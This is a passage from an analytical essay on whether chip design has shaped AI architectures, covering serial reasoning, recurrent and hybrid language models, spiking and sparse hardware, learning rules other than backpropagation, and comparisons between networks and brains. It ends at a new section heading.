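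The proof uses an idealized form of attention and a small change to how the network rescales its numbers, and it shows only that suitable weights exist. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion with fixed-precision numbers by proving that $T$ written steps are enough to evaluate any logic circuit with $T$ gates. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) notes that a transformer can simulate any Turing machine if there is no limit on the length of its working. Any defense of the impossibility claim based on TC0 therefore has to assume that the model can't write anything down.

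Writing out each step is slow. The 200-billion-weight model mentioned earlier, spread over 32 TPUs, needs at least 10 milliseconds per token because the chips have to read all the weights each time. At that speed, writing one token for each of 100,000 swaps takes about 17 minutes, while an ordinary processor could do the same swaps in about a millisecond. If a problem needs $n^2$ steps, an input of 1,000 tokens takes a million passes, or nearly three hours. Merrill and Sabharwal think a polynomial number of passes through a large model is probably impractical.

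Memory traffic also increases as the model writes, because for each new token, attention reads a stored record of every earlier one. A chain of $T$ tokens requires about $T^2/2$ of these reads, or 5 billion for a chain of 100,000. Serving many users at once lets them share each read of the weights, but each user has a separate record, and each chain still takes the same number of steps.

This is a weakness of accelerators, but engineers can avoid it on some tasks. A model that can write and run programs can run the swaps on the ordinary processor in the same server. The model then needs written reasoning on the accelerator only for long chains of steps that nobody can turn into a program.

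### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, argue that such chains are common, and that progress in reasoning, decision-making and predicting physical systems requires more steps in a row, not only more parallel computation. They compare this to Sudoku. In easy puzzles, people can fill in many squares independently, but in a hard puzzle each square depends on others, so extra helpers are of little use.

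Under their strict definition, a problem is "inherently serial" only if circuits of reasonable size can't solve it even when their depth grows as a power of the logarithm of the input's length. The swaps don't qualify, because the pairing method solves them within those limits. Rule 110 qualifies if another widely believed conjecture is true. It updates a row of cells, each on or off, and a cell's next value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. As far as anyone knows, the only general way to find the thousandth row is to work out nearly all the rows before it.

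Liu and colleagues also cite an experiment on four mathematics benchmarks, in which one long chain of reasoning scored higher than a majority vote among several shorter ones with the same total number of tokens. In another experiment they cite, which used a simulated humanoid robot, a network with 8 layers of 256 units did better than one with 4 layers of 4,096 units, although the wider network had roughly a hundred times as many weights. These results are good evidence that depth and width aren't interchangeable.

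The claim that mathematical questions are inherently serial is less convincing. The theory is about problems that can grow without limit, but a school mathematics problem might take only ten steps. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their arguments concern the worst case, and that a parallel method may solve most practical cases or find a good enough approximation. Physical prediction is similar. Predicting exactly where every billiard ball will be after a thousand collisions is hard, but people can't do that either.

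They also prove that a long computation doesn't always add useful depth. Diffusion models start from noise and clean it up over many rounds, but if the network at the core of one is inside TC0, even unlimited rounds can't take the model outside it, provided that the network is well trained and the size of the answer doesn't grow. For DiffusionGemma, which produces text this way, *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) gives an upper bound of 608,016 sequential steps if the drafts between rounds count as part of one hidden computation, compared with 21,235 for an ordinary Gemma 4 model. The theorem is a reason to doubt that diffusion models can make use of all those steps.

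Liu and colleagues recommend processors with faster clocks and less movement of data. Their example is the Cerebras CS-3, a computer built around a single chip the size of a silicon wafer, with very fast memory on the chip. Cerebras builds it to run neural networks, so they are recommending a better accelerator rather than a chip that works like a brain.

### Looping the same layers

A model can also do more sequential steps without writing anything, by passing its internal numbers through the same layers several times. In training, it can still process every position in the text at once, so only the loops have to run one after another. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) reports that these looped transformers can do any deterministic computation that written reasoning can do in the same number of iterations. If the number of iterations grows only with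 the logarithm of the input's length, they can also do computations that written reasoning can't, because each loop updates every position while a written step adds only one token.

According to *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026), two small looped models, HRM and TRM, can solve Sudoku, mazes and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI. These are narrow tasks where repeated correction helps, so success on them doesn't show that looping would help a general-purpose model as much.

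Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, tested it on language. They trained 116 models that each applied 20 layers to every token. Some had 20 different layers, and others repeated a smaller block 2, 4 or 8 times. If $N_{\text{once}}$ weights are used once and $N_{\text{rec}}$ weights are used $r$ times, they found that the model predicts text about as well as an ordinary one with

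$$N_{\text{once}} + r^{0.46} N_{\text{rec}}$$

weights. An exponent of 1 would mean that repeating a layer was as good as adding a new one, and 0 would mean that repeating it was useless. With four loops, a model with 410 million weights matched an ordinary one with 580 million, but cost as much to train as one with a billion.

So looping is an inefficient way to improve the prediction of ordinary text. But because every model had the same depth, the experiment measured what a model loses by reusing weights and couldn't show what it might gain from extra depth. Schwethelm and colleagues also mention earlier comparisons in which looped models recalled fewer facts than ordinary models given the same amount of computation, but matched or beat them on reasoning tests. A change to how the loops pass information along raised the exponent to 0.65, so looping may keep getting more efficient. Looped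 models run on GPUs, and whether companies adopt them will probably depend on how much those companies value reasoning relative to knowledge.

### The brain's hundred steps

Brains can perform far fewer steps in a row than chips can in the same time. A neuron takes a few milliseconds to respond to its inputs, while a chip's components switch in about a nanosecond. The computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard pointed out that quick recognition must therefore take few steps in a row. If someone recognizes a face in half a second and each neural step takes 5 milliseconds, there is time for only about 100. *Computing with structured connectionist networks* calls this the "hundred-step-rule" and contrasts it with the AI programs of its day, which took millions of steps to do similar tasks less well.

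The hundred-step rule was originally an argument for parallel models of the mind, so it poses a problem for the view that parallel hardware is the obstacle to intelligence. A neural step involves more computation than one of Brown-Cohen's elementary operations, because a neuron combines thousands of inputs. Adding 10,000 numbers in pairs takes 14 rounds, so with a multiplication and a threshold, each neural step might count as 16 operations in sequence, and 100 steps as 1,600. If a neuron's branches make it equivalent to a network of eight layers, as the most detailed imitations of neurons suggest, the total could be nearer 13,000. The upper bound for one pass of Gemma 3 is similar, at 11,662. The comparison is crude, but it gives no reason to think that a single pass involves far fewer sequential operations than the brain uses to recognize something at a glance.

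The brain carries out longer chains of computation by feeding its activity back into itself. In an hour, it has time for about 700,000 neural steps in sequence. A language model that generates a token every 10 milliseconds makes 360,000 passes in that hour, each with thousands of elementary steps. If general intelligence depended on very long chains of computation, the slowness of neurons would be a reason not to copy them.

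The brain may have an advantage over language models in how much information it carries from one step to the next. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits. The model can also use stored results from earlier passes, but a late layer's result can reach an early layer only through the token. In the brain, billions of neurons can pass on their activity directly, without putting it into words. Looped models, which run the same layers repeatedly, come closer to this, and so do models that feed their internal numbers back in place of a written token.

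Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind suggest that developers may want to avoid such designs, because people can check a model's reasoning more easily if long chains of it have to pass through readable text. If companies take this advice, language models will stay less recurrent than brains for safety reasons, even where GPUs could run more recurrent ones.

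## How rival designs fare when hardware stops holding them back

If good designs lose to the standard transformer only because they run badly on GPUs, they should start to win once that problem is fixed. Engineers have now fixed it for several rival designs, sometimes by rewriting the design's mathematics to suit a GPU and sometimes by building a chip for it.

### Making recurrence parallel

Recurrent networks lost to transformers in 2017 partly because a chip running them had to process text one word at a time. Early state-space models such as S4 avoided this by updating their running summary of the text with the same constants at every token, which let a program process a whole text as one long convolution. But such a model treats a filler word and a crucial name alike. A network with S4 layers scored 18.3% on selective copying, a test in which a model has to repeat certain tokens scattered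 among irrelevant ones.

*Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) let the constants depend on the current token, so the network could ignore one token and retain the next. With this one change, the same network scored 97.0%. The change ruled out convolution, so Gu and Dao used a scan to avoid going token by token. A scan computes the running result at every position in a list. In an example from *SSM-RDU* (2025), a scan for a running total turns 2, 4, 6, 8 into 0, 2, 6, 12, where each entry is the sum of all the numbers before it.

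In Mamba, the scan accumulates updates. For a single number $h$ in the summary, each token supplies a multiplier $a$ and an addition $b$, and two updates in a row make another update of the same form:

$$h_2 = (a_2 a_1)\,h_0 + (a_2 b_1 + b_2)$$

For example, "halve it and add 4" followed by "halve it and add 1" is the same as "quarter it and add 3". A chip can therefore combine the updates in pairs, as it can with a list of swaps. The simplest parallel scan handles 1,024 tokens in 10 rounds but does about 10,000 combinations, compared with about 1,000 for a sequential program. Gu and Dao chose a version that takes more rounds but does much less total work.

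Memory was the other obstacle. The running summary is many times larger than the layer's input, and writing it to main memory at every token would cancel out the time saved. Gu and Dao's program loads the constants into the GPU's small, fast on-chip memory, runs the scan there, and writes back only the outputs. During training it recalculates the summaries when needed instead of storing them. On an A100 this was up to three times faster than earlier methods. The scan still doesn't fit the GPU perfectly. *SF-Mamba* (2026) points out that the GPU's scan routine works in groups of 32 threads, so even a very short sequence occupies a full group.

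Mamba's largest version, with 2.8 billion weights, averaged 63.3% on a set of common-sense and reading tests. Pythia, a transformer of the same size trained on the same text, averaged 59.1%, and a Pythia with 6.9 billion weights reached 61.7%. Mamba also generated text about five times faster than transformers of similar size, because it doesn't keep a growing record of earlier tokens. Pythia was a fairly weak baseline, though. Gu and Dao claimed only that Mamba matched the best transformer recipe they knew, and they tested that on models with up to 1.3 billion weights.

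### Whether the lead lasted

Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, trained several designs at seven sizes on the same data, with the same optimizer settings. Besides Mamba-2, the successor to Mamba, they tested Gated DeltaNet (GDN), a newer recurrent layer. They measured how many bits each model would need, on average, to encode a byte of the correct text, so lower is better:

| Design | 60 million weights | 1 billion weights |
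|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 1.155 | 0.682 |
| Mamba-2 | 1.146 | 0.718 |
| GDN | 1.080 | 0.677 |
| Three GDN layers to one attention layer | 1.077 | 0.669 |

Mamba-2 was slightly ahead of the transformer at the smallest size, 60 million weights, but clearly behind at the largest, so the result at the smallest size alone would have been misleading. GDN stayed ahead, but its lead shrank from 0.075 to 0.005. The mixed design kept the largest lead, 0.013. The sizes are nominal, and the GDN models had somewhat more weights than the transformers, so the smallest differences don't mean much.

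### Why most large models keep some attention

A recurrent layer has to fit everything it stores into a summary of fixed size, so it loses whatever doesn't fit. For a text of 32,000 tokens, the kind of attention layer that uses the most memory stores 512 mebibytes, while a recurrent GDN layer in Olmo Hybrid stores about 1 mebibyte however long the text is. Merrill and colleagues gave a GDN network a short program that set 128 bits, then had it report one of them. It was right 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The transformer was nearly perfect at this but failed at following long series of updates, which the GDN network did well. The network that mixed both kinds of layer could do both tasks. It also stayed nearly perfect on a task that combined them, following pointers as they moved and then looking up a bit, while both pure networks got worse as the task got harder.

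Such mixtures are called hybrids, and their recurrent layers do more than save memory. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) finds that these layers help construct the question, and the attention layers look up the answer in the earlier text.

Companies have scaled hybrids much further than purely recurrent models. *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) puts Mamba and two other attention-free designs at under 15 billion weights. The largest Qwen3.5 model, a hybrid, has 397 billion. According to *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026), 45 of its 60 layers are recurrent Gated DeltaNet layers and 15 are attention. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, with 69 recurrent layers and 24 attention layers. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) finds that attention typically makes up about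 a quarter of the layers in the 2026 hybrids it compares. Hybrids are not the settled choice, though. The *Kwai Summary Attention V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes DeepSeek-V4.1 as keeping attention but compressing it and making it sparse.

Kimi (2026) reports that K3, a network in which three-quarters of the layers are recurrent, trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol but beats the other models tested. A mostly recurrent network can therefore get close to the best models, at least on its developer's own tests. The designs of the leading closed models aren't public, so those models may also combine recurrent layers with other kinds. Kimi also claims that K3 turns computation into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor, K2. But that figure reflects all the changes between the two models, including new data and training methods, so it doesn't show how much recurrence contributed.

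Recurrent layers are still improving. K3 uses Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), which looks up the value stored in its memory under a certain key for each new token and writes in only the difference between that value and the new one. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that replacing GDN with KDA in models with 5 to 15 billion weights raised scores on a hard set of exam questions by 5 points. If one refinement can still add that much, the recurrent designs of a few years ago probably had a lot of room to improve.

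### A controlled test at 7 billion weights

The best comparison so far is between Olmo Hybrid and Olmo 3, two models from the Allen Institute for AI with about 7 billion weights each. In Olmo 3, three-quarters of the layers use attention that reaches back only 4,096 tokens. To make Olmo Hybrid, Merrill and colleagues replaced those layers with GDN, kept nearly everything else the same, and trained on up to 6 trillion tokens. Olmo Hybrid reached Olmo 3's accuracy on the MMLU exam questions with 49% fewer tokens. Since the two models trained at about the same speed, it needed about half the computation.

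The hybrid did especially well on long texts. On a test with 64,000 tokens, it scored 85.0% to Olmo 3's 70.9%, though part of the gap came from a different method of adapting the model to long texts. With the same method as Olmo 3, the hybrid scored 76.9%.

Merrill and colleagues then gave both models the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, using a recipe developed for Olmo 3. The hybrid kept its lead in knowledge but scored only 10.2% on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, where Olmo 3 scored 20.4%. They think training data adapted to the hybrid could improve this, which is plausible, but nobody has shown it yet.

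Software was also a problem for the hybrid. In the standard program for running language models, it initially scored well only in a slow mode, because small rounding errors otherwise built up in its recurrent layers. At 4,000 tokens this mode cut its speed from about 3,000 tokens a second to about 1,500, below Olmo 3's 2,200. Later fixes recovered much of the lost speed. The hardware lottery includes software, which in this case slowed a design that GPUs run well.

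GPU-hours are a rough guide to energy use. Merrill and colleagues projected that generating 32,000-token answers for a large round of reinforcement learning would take 73,800 GPU-hours with Olmo 3 and 44,200 with the hybrid, or 58,900 with the hybrid in its slow mode. Olmo 3 uses an inefficient form of attention for its size, so a more efficient transformer would narrow the gap. The saving also depends on sequence length. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) cites earlier work in which recurrent layers of this kind were faster than attention only from about 8,000 tokens.

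I think recurrence is the best evidence for the selection claim. Researchers largely gave up on recurrent language models when transformers arrived, but a version that suited the chips turned out to save perhaps half the training data. However, the revival required new ideas, such as making constants depend on the token, and it happened on the same GPUs that had put recurrence at a disadvantage.

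### Training networks that spike

Spiking networks have a problem that no chip can remove. Backpropagation needs to know how the output would respond to a slight change in each weight. A spiking neuron with voltage $v$ and threshold $\theta$ outputs

$$s = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } v \ge \theta \\ 0 & \text{if } v < \theta \end{cases}$$

A slight change in the voltage nearly always leaves this output the same, so the derivative is zero. The output jumps exactly at the threshold, and the derivative doesn't exist there. Backpropagation multiplies the error signal by the derivative at each neuron, so a derivative of zero reduces the signal to zero.

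The usual remedy is a surrogate gradient. The network still spikes normally on the way forward, but on the way back the program pretends that the jump was a smooth slope. One common choice is

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial v} \approx \frac{1}{(1 + 10\,|v - \theta|)^2}$$

A neuron whose voltage was 0.1 below the threshold gets a slope of 1/4, and one that was 1 below gets 1/121. Weights that nearly made a neuron fire therefore change much more than weights that left it far below the threshold. The result points in a useful enough direction to train networks with many layers, even though it isn't the true gradient.

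Training this way takes a lot of memory because the program has to store every neuron's voltage at every time step. A network that runs for 100 steps needs roughly 100 times the memory of one that runs for a single step. Researchers therefore usually train spiking networks on GPUs and move them to a neuromorphic chip afterwards, or train an ordinary network and convert it to a spiking one.

### Spiking language models and the machines to run them

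In 2025, researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences released SpikingBrain, which they built mostly by converting an ordinary transformer, Qwen2.5-7B. They replaced its attention with kinds that need less computation and trained it further on about 150 billion tokens, using hundreds of GPUs from the Chinese company MetaX. Then they turned the values that pass between layers into counts of spikes. The model with 7 billion weights kept about 90% of the original's performance, and they also made one with 76 billion weights.

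About 69% of the spike signals were zero, and a neuromorphic chip could skip those. The researchers estimated that this would reduce the energy for arithmetic by 97.7% compared with 16-bit multiplication and by 85.2% compared with 8-bit multiplication, which GPUs also support. Neither figure includes the energy for moving data. The model's most quoted result, that it starts answering a prompt of 4 million tokens over 100 times sooner, came from its more efficient attention, not from the spikes.

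The missing 10% can't fairly be attributed to spikes alone. Qwen2.5 had trained on 18 trillion tokens, over 100 times as many as the conversion used, and replacing the attention probably reduced performance too. But SpikingBrain also isn't evidence that spiking networks learn well by themselves, since most of its knowledge came from a transformer.

In another 2025 project, a team that included Intel researchers put a language model with 370 million weights on Loihi 2. Each weight was −1, 0 or 1, so the chip could add and subtract instead of multiplying. In preliminary results, the model produced up to three times as many tokens per second as transformers on a small GPU for portable devices, and used half the energy. Both the model and the chip differed, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

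The largest neuromorphic machines have far more neurons, but they have produced few results that can be compared with those from GPUs yet. Intel's Hala Point (2024) has 1,152 Loihi 2 chips, 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, and draws up to 2,600 watts. The language model Kimi K3 has over 20 times as many weights as Hala Point has synapses. Zhejiang University's Darwin Monkey (2025) has over 2 billion neurons and draws about 2,000 watts. Its makers say it has run a model from DeepSeek, but this doesn't show that it can do so efficiently.

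IBM's NorthPole may be the most successful brain-inspired chip for language models, and it doesn't use spikes. It keeps all the weights in memory beside its arithmetic units and does ordinary matrix arithmetic with low-precision numbers. In 2024, IBM ran a model with 3 billion weights on 16 of these chips and produced each token in under a millisecond. IBM reported that this was about 73 times as energy-efficient as the fastest-responding GPU in its comparison. GPUs are least efficient when running small batches at such speeds, but the result still suggests that keeping memory near the processor matters more for these models than sending spikes.

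### Why scattered zeros save so little

Researchers can often set most of a network's weights to zero without losing much accuracy. If 90% of the weights are zero, a chip should in principle need a tenth of the arithmetic. But a systolic array saves no time, because the inputs still pass through every cell. Suppose a GPU handles 32 weights together and can skip a group only if all of them are zero. With 90% of the weights zero, and the zeros in random places, the chance of that is

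$$0.9^{32} \approx 3.4\%$$

Even storage shrinks by less than the share of weights removed, because the program also has to record the position of each remaining weight. If a weight takes 16 bits and its position takes 8, the compressed version is smaller than the original only when fewer than two-thirds of the weights remain.

Chips built to skip scattered zeros need extra circuits to match each remaining weight with the right input, and queues to keep some multipliers from waiting while others catch up. Yoon, Ryu and Kim (2026) note in *Sparse-on-Dense* that in one such chip, SCNN, the queues and the circuits that route results take up 3.75 times the area of the multipliers. They ask whether it is better to fill that space with ordinary multipliers and let most of them multiply by zero.

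In their design, the weights stay compressed in memory, and a small unit puts the zeros back just before the numbers enter an ordinary systolic array. The unit is only about 2% of the size of the array. The chip does all the useless multiplications but saves energy by moving less data. Yoon and colleagues compared it with four sparse designs, using circuit designs for the same 28-nanometre process instead of finished chips:

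- On AlexNet, an image network, it did 11.9 times as much useful work per unit of chip area as SCNN.
- On a version of BERT, an early language transformer, that kept a third of its weights, it did 1.4 times as much as a chip called ESE, with 3.2 times the energy efficiency.
- On a version of BERT that kept about an eighth, ESE did more work per unit of area, although the new design was still 1.8 times as energy-efficient.

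The dense array is more than a historical accident, because its circuits are so small and regular that wasting most of them can be more efficient than avoiding the waste. It loses this advantage when zeros are common enough, which in the comparison with ESE happened when about 20% of the weights remained. Activity in a brain is probably far sparser than that. The tests covered only older networks that researchers had trained densely and then pruned, and pruning lowered BERT's accuracy by about 3 points.

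A 2023 experiment at Cerebras is closer to a real test, because the company's chip can skip individual zeros during training. Researchers fixed 75% of the weights of a 1.3-billion-weight language model at zero for the initial training, then let all the weights change during final training on particular tasks. The model did about as well on those tasks as a dense one, and its initial training took 2.5 times fewer operations. That saving is useful, but too small to suggest that dense training is a mistake.

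### Zeros in convenient places

Engineers can get more speed from sparsity by restricting where the zeros may go. Since the A100, NVIDIA's GPUs have supported a pattern in which two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. The chip stores the other two weights with their positions and can do the multiplication up to twice as fast. Yoon and colleagues note that fixed patterns usually reduce accuracy more than choosing freely which weights to remove, because they require removing some useful weights.

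Mixture-of-experts models go much further. They replace a large feed-forward network with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. The other experts count as zero for that token, but each one that runs is an ordinary dense matrix. Kimi K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token. *Kimi K3* (2026) reports 104 billion active weights out of 2.8 trillion, or 3.7%, and the figure for Kimi K2 was about 3.2% (*Kimi K2*, 2025).

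K3 therefore does about 27 times less arithmetic per token than a dense model of the same size. The energy saving is smaller, because the machine still has to hold all the weights and send tokens between chips. At 4 bits each, the weights take up 1.4 trillion bytes, enough to fill the memory of 18 H100s. K3 also needs larger batches. If the router spreads tokens evenly, each expert gets one token in 56, so a batch needs about 17,000 tokens to give every expert 300. A small user can't easily fill batches that large, and Kimi recommends running K3 on at least 64 accelerators.

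The selection claim predicts the success of mixtures of experts, since the form of sparsity that won is the one that turns into large matrix multiplications. But when the first form of sparsity ran badly, researchers found one that ran well instead of dropping a good idea, and that form now saves far more arithmetic than pruning usually does.

### Learning without backpropagation

Backpropagation sends precise error signals back through the same weights that carried the signals forward, and few neuroscientists think the brain does exactly this. In several alternatives, each connection changes according to nearby activity.

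In equilibrium propagation, the network first settles into a stable state. Then a small force of strength $\beta$ pushes the output towards the right answer, and the network settles again. Each weight between neurons $i$ and $j$ changes according to the difference:

$$\Delta w_{ij} \propto \frac{1}{\beta}\left(s_i^{\beta} s_j^{\beta} - s_i^{0} s_j^{0}\right)$$

where $s^0$ is a neuron's activity before the push and $s^\beta$ its activity after. In 2022, Axel Laborieux and Friedemann Zenke matched backpropagation with a version of this method on ImageNet, using pictures shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels.

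In predictive coding, each layer of a network predicts the activity of the next. The neurons first adjust their activity to reduce the prediction errors, and then the weights change to reduce the remaining errors. In benchmarks from 2024, predictive coding matched backpropagation on small colour images in networks with five to seven layers but fell behind in deeper ones. A 2025 method trained predictive coding networks with up to 128 layers, though only on simple tasks such as recognizing handwritten digits.

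Hinton's forward-forward algorithm (2022) drops the backward pass. It shows the network real and fake examples, and each layer learns to respond strongly to the real ones and weakly to the fakes. Its error rate on handwritten digits was 1.36%, about the same as backpropagation's, but training took longer. It did slightly worse than backpropagation on small colour pictures.

All of these tests are tiny by the standards of language models, partly because GPUs run these methods slowly. On a GPU, equilibrium propagation has to simulate the network settling step by step, whereas a suitable analog circuit would settle by itself. But slow hardware can't explain everything, because researchers can still compare accuracy after the same number of examples, and on that measure these methods have at best matched standard deep learning.

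Equilibrium propagation, too, can probably do no better than match backpropagation, because as the push gets weaker, its weight changes approach those that backpropagation would make in the same network. A chip that used it could be much cheaper to train, which matters for the cost claim, but there is no reason to expect it to learn things that backpropagation can't.

### What a fair comparison would hold equal

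Rival designs have had far less money and attention than the transformer, so losing to it is only weak evidence against them. Using the same data and the same number of operations makes a comparison fairer, but the training settings also affect the result. Merrill and colleagues trained the hybrid largely with settings chosen for Olmo 3, a transformer, which makes its win more impressive and its poor result in competition mathematics weaker evidence against it. Giving each design the same number of trial runs to find its own settings would be fairer.

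Researchers also need to compare designs at the same number of tokens and at the same training time. *Systolic Linear Attention* (2026), which adapts a recurrent layer to the grid of a TPU, compares versions both ways, but only with a model of 275 million weights and timed runs of three to six minutes.

Comparisons between chips should use the same manufacturing process, the same batch size and models of equal accuracy, and should count the energy of the whole machine. The Loihi 2 and NorthPole results don't meet all of these conditions. Each comparison should also test several model sizes, because otherwise a design like Mamba-2 can look better than it is.

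Such tests are affordable for designs that run well on GPUs. Training Olmo Hybrid took about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ operations. On H100s at 40% of their peak speed, that is about 180,000 GPU-hours, or roughly \$370,000 at \$2 an hour. The same test would cost about \$3.7 million for a design that ran ten times slower, not counting the cost of tuning the design.

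## What trained networks share with brains, what they lack, and whether chips explain it

If dense matrix arithmetic were the wrong kind of computation for intelligence, we might expect networks trained on accelerators to organize information quite differently from brains. Neuroscientists can check whether they do by comparing the numbers inside a network with recordings of brain activity.

### How to make a brain score

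Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021), in *The neural architecture of language*, compared 43 language models with recordings from people who were reading or listening. For each model they did the following:

1. They took recordings of activity at many points in the brain's language areas while people read a set of sentences.
2. They ran the same sentences through the model and recorded the numbers in one of its layers.
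3. Using some of the sentences, they found the weighted sum of the model's numbers that best predicted the activity at each point.
4. They used these weighted sums to predict the activity for the remaining sentences, and calculated the correlation $r$ between prediction and recording.
5. They divided $r$ by a ceiling, an estimate of the highest correlation that the noise in the recordings allows:

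$$\text{brain score} = \frac{r}{r_{\text{ceiling}}}$$

The best model was GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights. It scored close to 100% on two sets of recordings and 32% on a third. But the ceilings were low. On the main set the ceiling was a correlation of 0.32, which accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in a signal ($0.32^2 \approx 0.10$). A score of 100% therefore means that the model predicted as much as any model could from such noisy recordings, but most of the variation in them was still unexplained.

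Models that predicted the next word better also tended to have higher brain scores, with a correlation of 0.44. Schrimpf and colleagues took this as evidence that the brain's language areas also work by prediction. Even untrained models with random weights scored well above chance.

### How much of the score is about language

Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, reanalysed the same recordings and found that the choice of test sentences could explain many of the results. The earlier team had chosen these sentences at random, so a test sentence often came from the same passage as sentences used for fitting. Brain scans change slowly, so neighbouring sentences produce similar recordings whatever the sentences mean.

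To see how much this mattered, Feghhi and colleagues built a model that contained no language, only information about which sentences were close together in time. It predicted brain activity better than GPT-2 XL did, and in the main dataset's two experiments it accounted for 82% and 63% of what GPT-2 XL had explained.

They then kept each passage entirely in the fitting set or entirely in the test set. Most of GPT-2 XL's remaining success came from the length of each sentence, its position in the passage, and a fixed list of numbers for each word, the same in every context. Sentence length and position accounted for all of the untrained model's success.

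*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) applied stricter controls to other recordings. For example, a model's numbers had to predict brain activity better when matched to the right moments than when shifted to the wrong ones. None of the 146 final comparisons passed all the tests. The tests may be too strict, because one person's brain recordings, used in place of a model to predict another's, also failed on one of the datasets. Jia says the result isn't a general verdict on language models. Using a looser standard, *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (2026) found that 67 of 432 comparisons held up, but the average gain per participant over a simple baseline was indistinguishable from zero.

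To test whether the features a model shares with brains are useful, changing the model is better than using it to predict brain recordings. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) describes models trained to lose the features that predicted brain activity while still predicting text. These models did worse on language tests than models that had comparable training but kept those features. So the shared features seem to be useful, although removing them may also have removed information about words that any good language model needs.

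### Whether larger models are more like brains

Scaling doesn't seem to make networks steadily more brain-like. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *From Language to Cognition*, followed eight models, with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, through training on about 300 billion tokens. Brain scores rose sharply early on, peaked after 2 to 8 billion tokens, then levelled off or fell. Size didn't reliably predict the score once the researchers used the same number of units from each model, a control that matters because a larger model gives the regression more numbers to work with.

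The score closely tracked the models' skill at grammar, and it levelled off while their knowledge and reasoning kept improving. AlKhamissi and colleagues think this is because the brain's language areas deal mainly with grammar and similar structure. People with damage confined to these areas can lose language and still do mathematics, so researchers may have to compare a model's reasoning with other parts of the brain.

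Other results disagree about the details:

- *Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025) compared 594 vision models and 36 language models, and found that better performance went with closer alignment, though with diminishing returns.
- *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026) found that models with 3 billion weights matched brains about as well as models with 7 to 14 billion, while models with 1 to 1.5 billion did worse.
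- *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024) reports on more than 600 vision models. Larger ones kept getting closer to primates' behaviour, but their match to neural recordings levelled off.

Most of these results fit a curve in which brain scores rise quickly and then flatten. The networks' abilities kept improving after the scores flattened, so the flattening isn't a limit on intelligence. It also isn't evidence about chips, because an ordinary processor running the same network would produce the same internal numbers, apart from rounding, and so the same brain score.

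### A workspace that nobody designed

Global workspace theory holds that the brain does most of its work in specialized processes that run automatically and separately. A small part of the information they handle enters a shared "workspace", where many other processes can use it and people can report it and reason with it.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in Anthropic's Claude models. They started from the idea that the contents of a workspace should be things the model is ready to put into words. If $h_{\ell,t}$ is the list of numbers at layer $\ell$ for token $t$, they calculated how small changes to it affect the last layer at that token and later ones, then averaged over a thousand texts:

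$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Multiplying $h_{\ell,t}$ by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's normal output step gives a list of words that the numbers tend to make the model output, now or later. The averaging removes effects that occur only in a single text. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the part of the model's activity that corresponds to these words. It accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in any layer.

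The researchers had searched only for words the model could output, but they found that the model also used these words to reason. When they asked it to work out $3^2 - 2$ silently while writing an unrelated sentence, the J-space contained 9 and then 7. In another experiment, they replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while the model was reading a Spanish passage. The model then identified the passage as French and gave the franc as the country's old currency, but it continued the passage in Spanish. With the J-space suppressed, the model could still write fluently but struggled with multi-step reasoning.

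*Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) describes a test of self-control. The model read about croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower, with instructions to name a country other than the one implied. When the researchers removed "France" from the early layers of the J-space, the model wrongly answered "France" about five times as often. It could still name France when asked to.

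Gurnee and colleagues don't claim to have found the brain's full arrangement. The model has no clearly separate processors competing to enter the workspace, and information spreads through it in a single forward pass instead of around loops. In people, a stimulus enters the workspace suddenly and more or less completely, which Dehaene and Naccache call ignition. Later analyses found that the model does settle on one interpretation of ambiguous evidence in its later layers, but it is still unclear how similar this is to ignition. Capacity may also differ, since human working memory holds perhaps three or four items and the J-space seems to hold about six coherent ideas. Gurnee and colleagues also take no position on whether the model experiences anything.

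The evidence has limits. The method can only find concepts that correspond to single tokens, so it may miss part of the structure. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* shows that the company invited Dehaene and Naccache to comment. They helped develop the theory that the finding appears to support.

Even so, a network trained on accelerators developed a structure with several of the workspace's functions without anyone building it in. This is evidence against the view that such functions require neurons or chips modelled on them. Dehaene and Naccache consider the physical details largely irrelevant to whether a machine can do conscious processing.

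They also point out that Claude has little activity of its own when no text is coming in or going out, and that its connections don't change as a result of a conversation. The lack of independent activity comes from the network's design, not the chips, since GPUs can run recurrent networks. Hardware does contribute to the lack of lasting memory, though.

### A hundred million words

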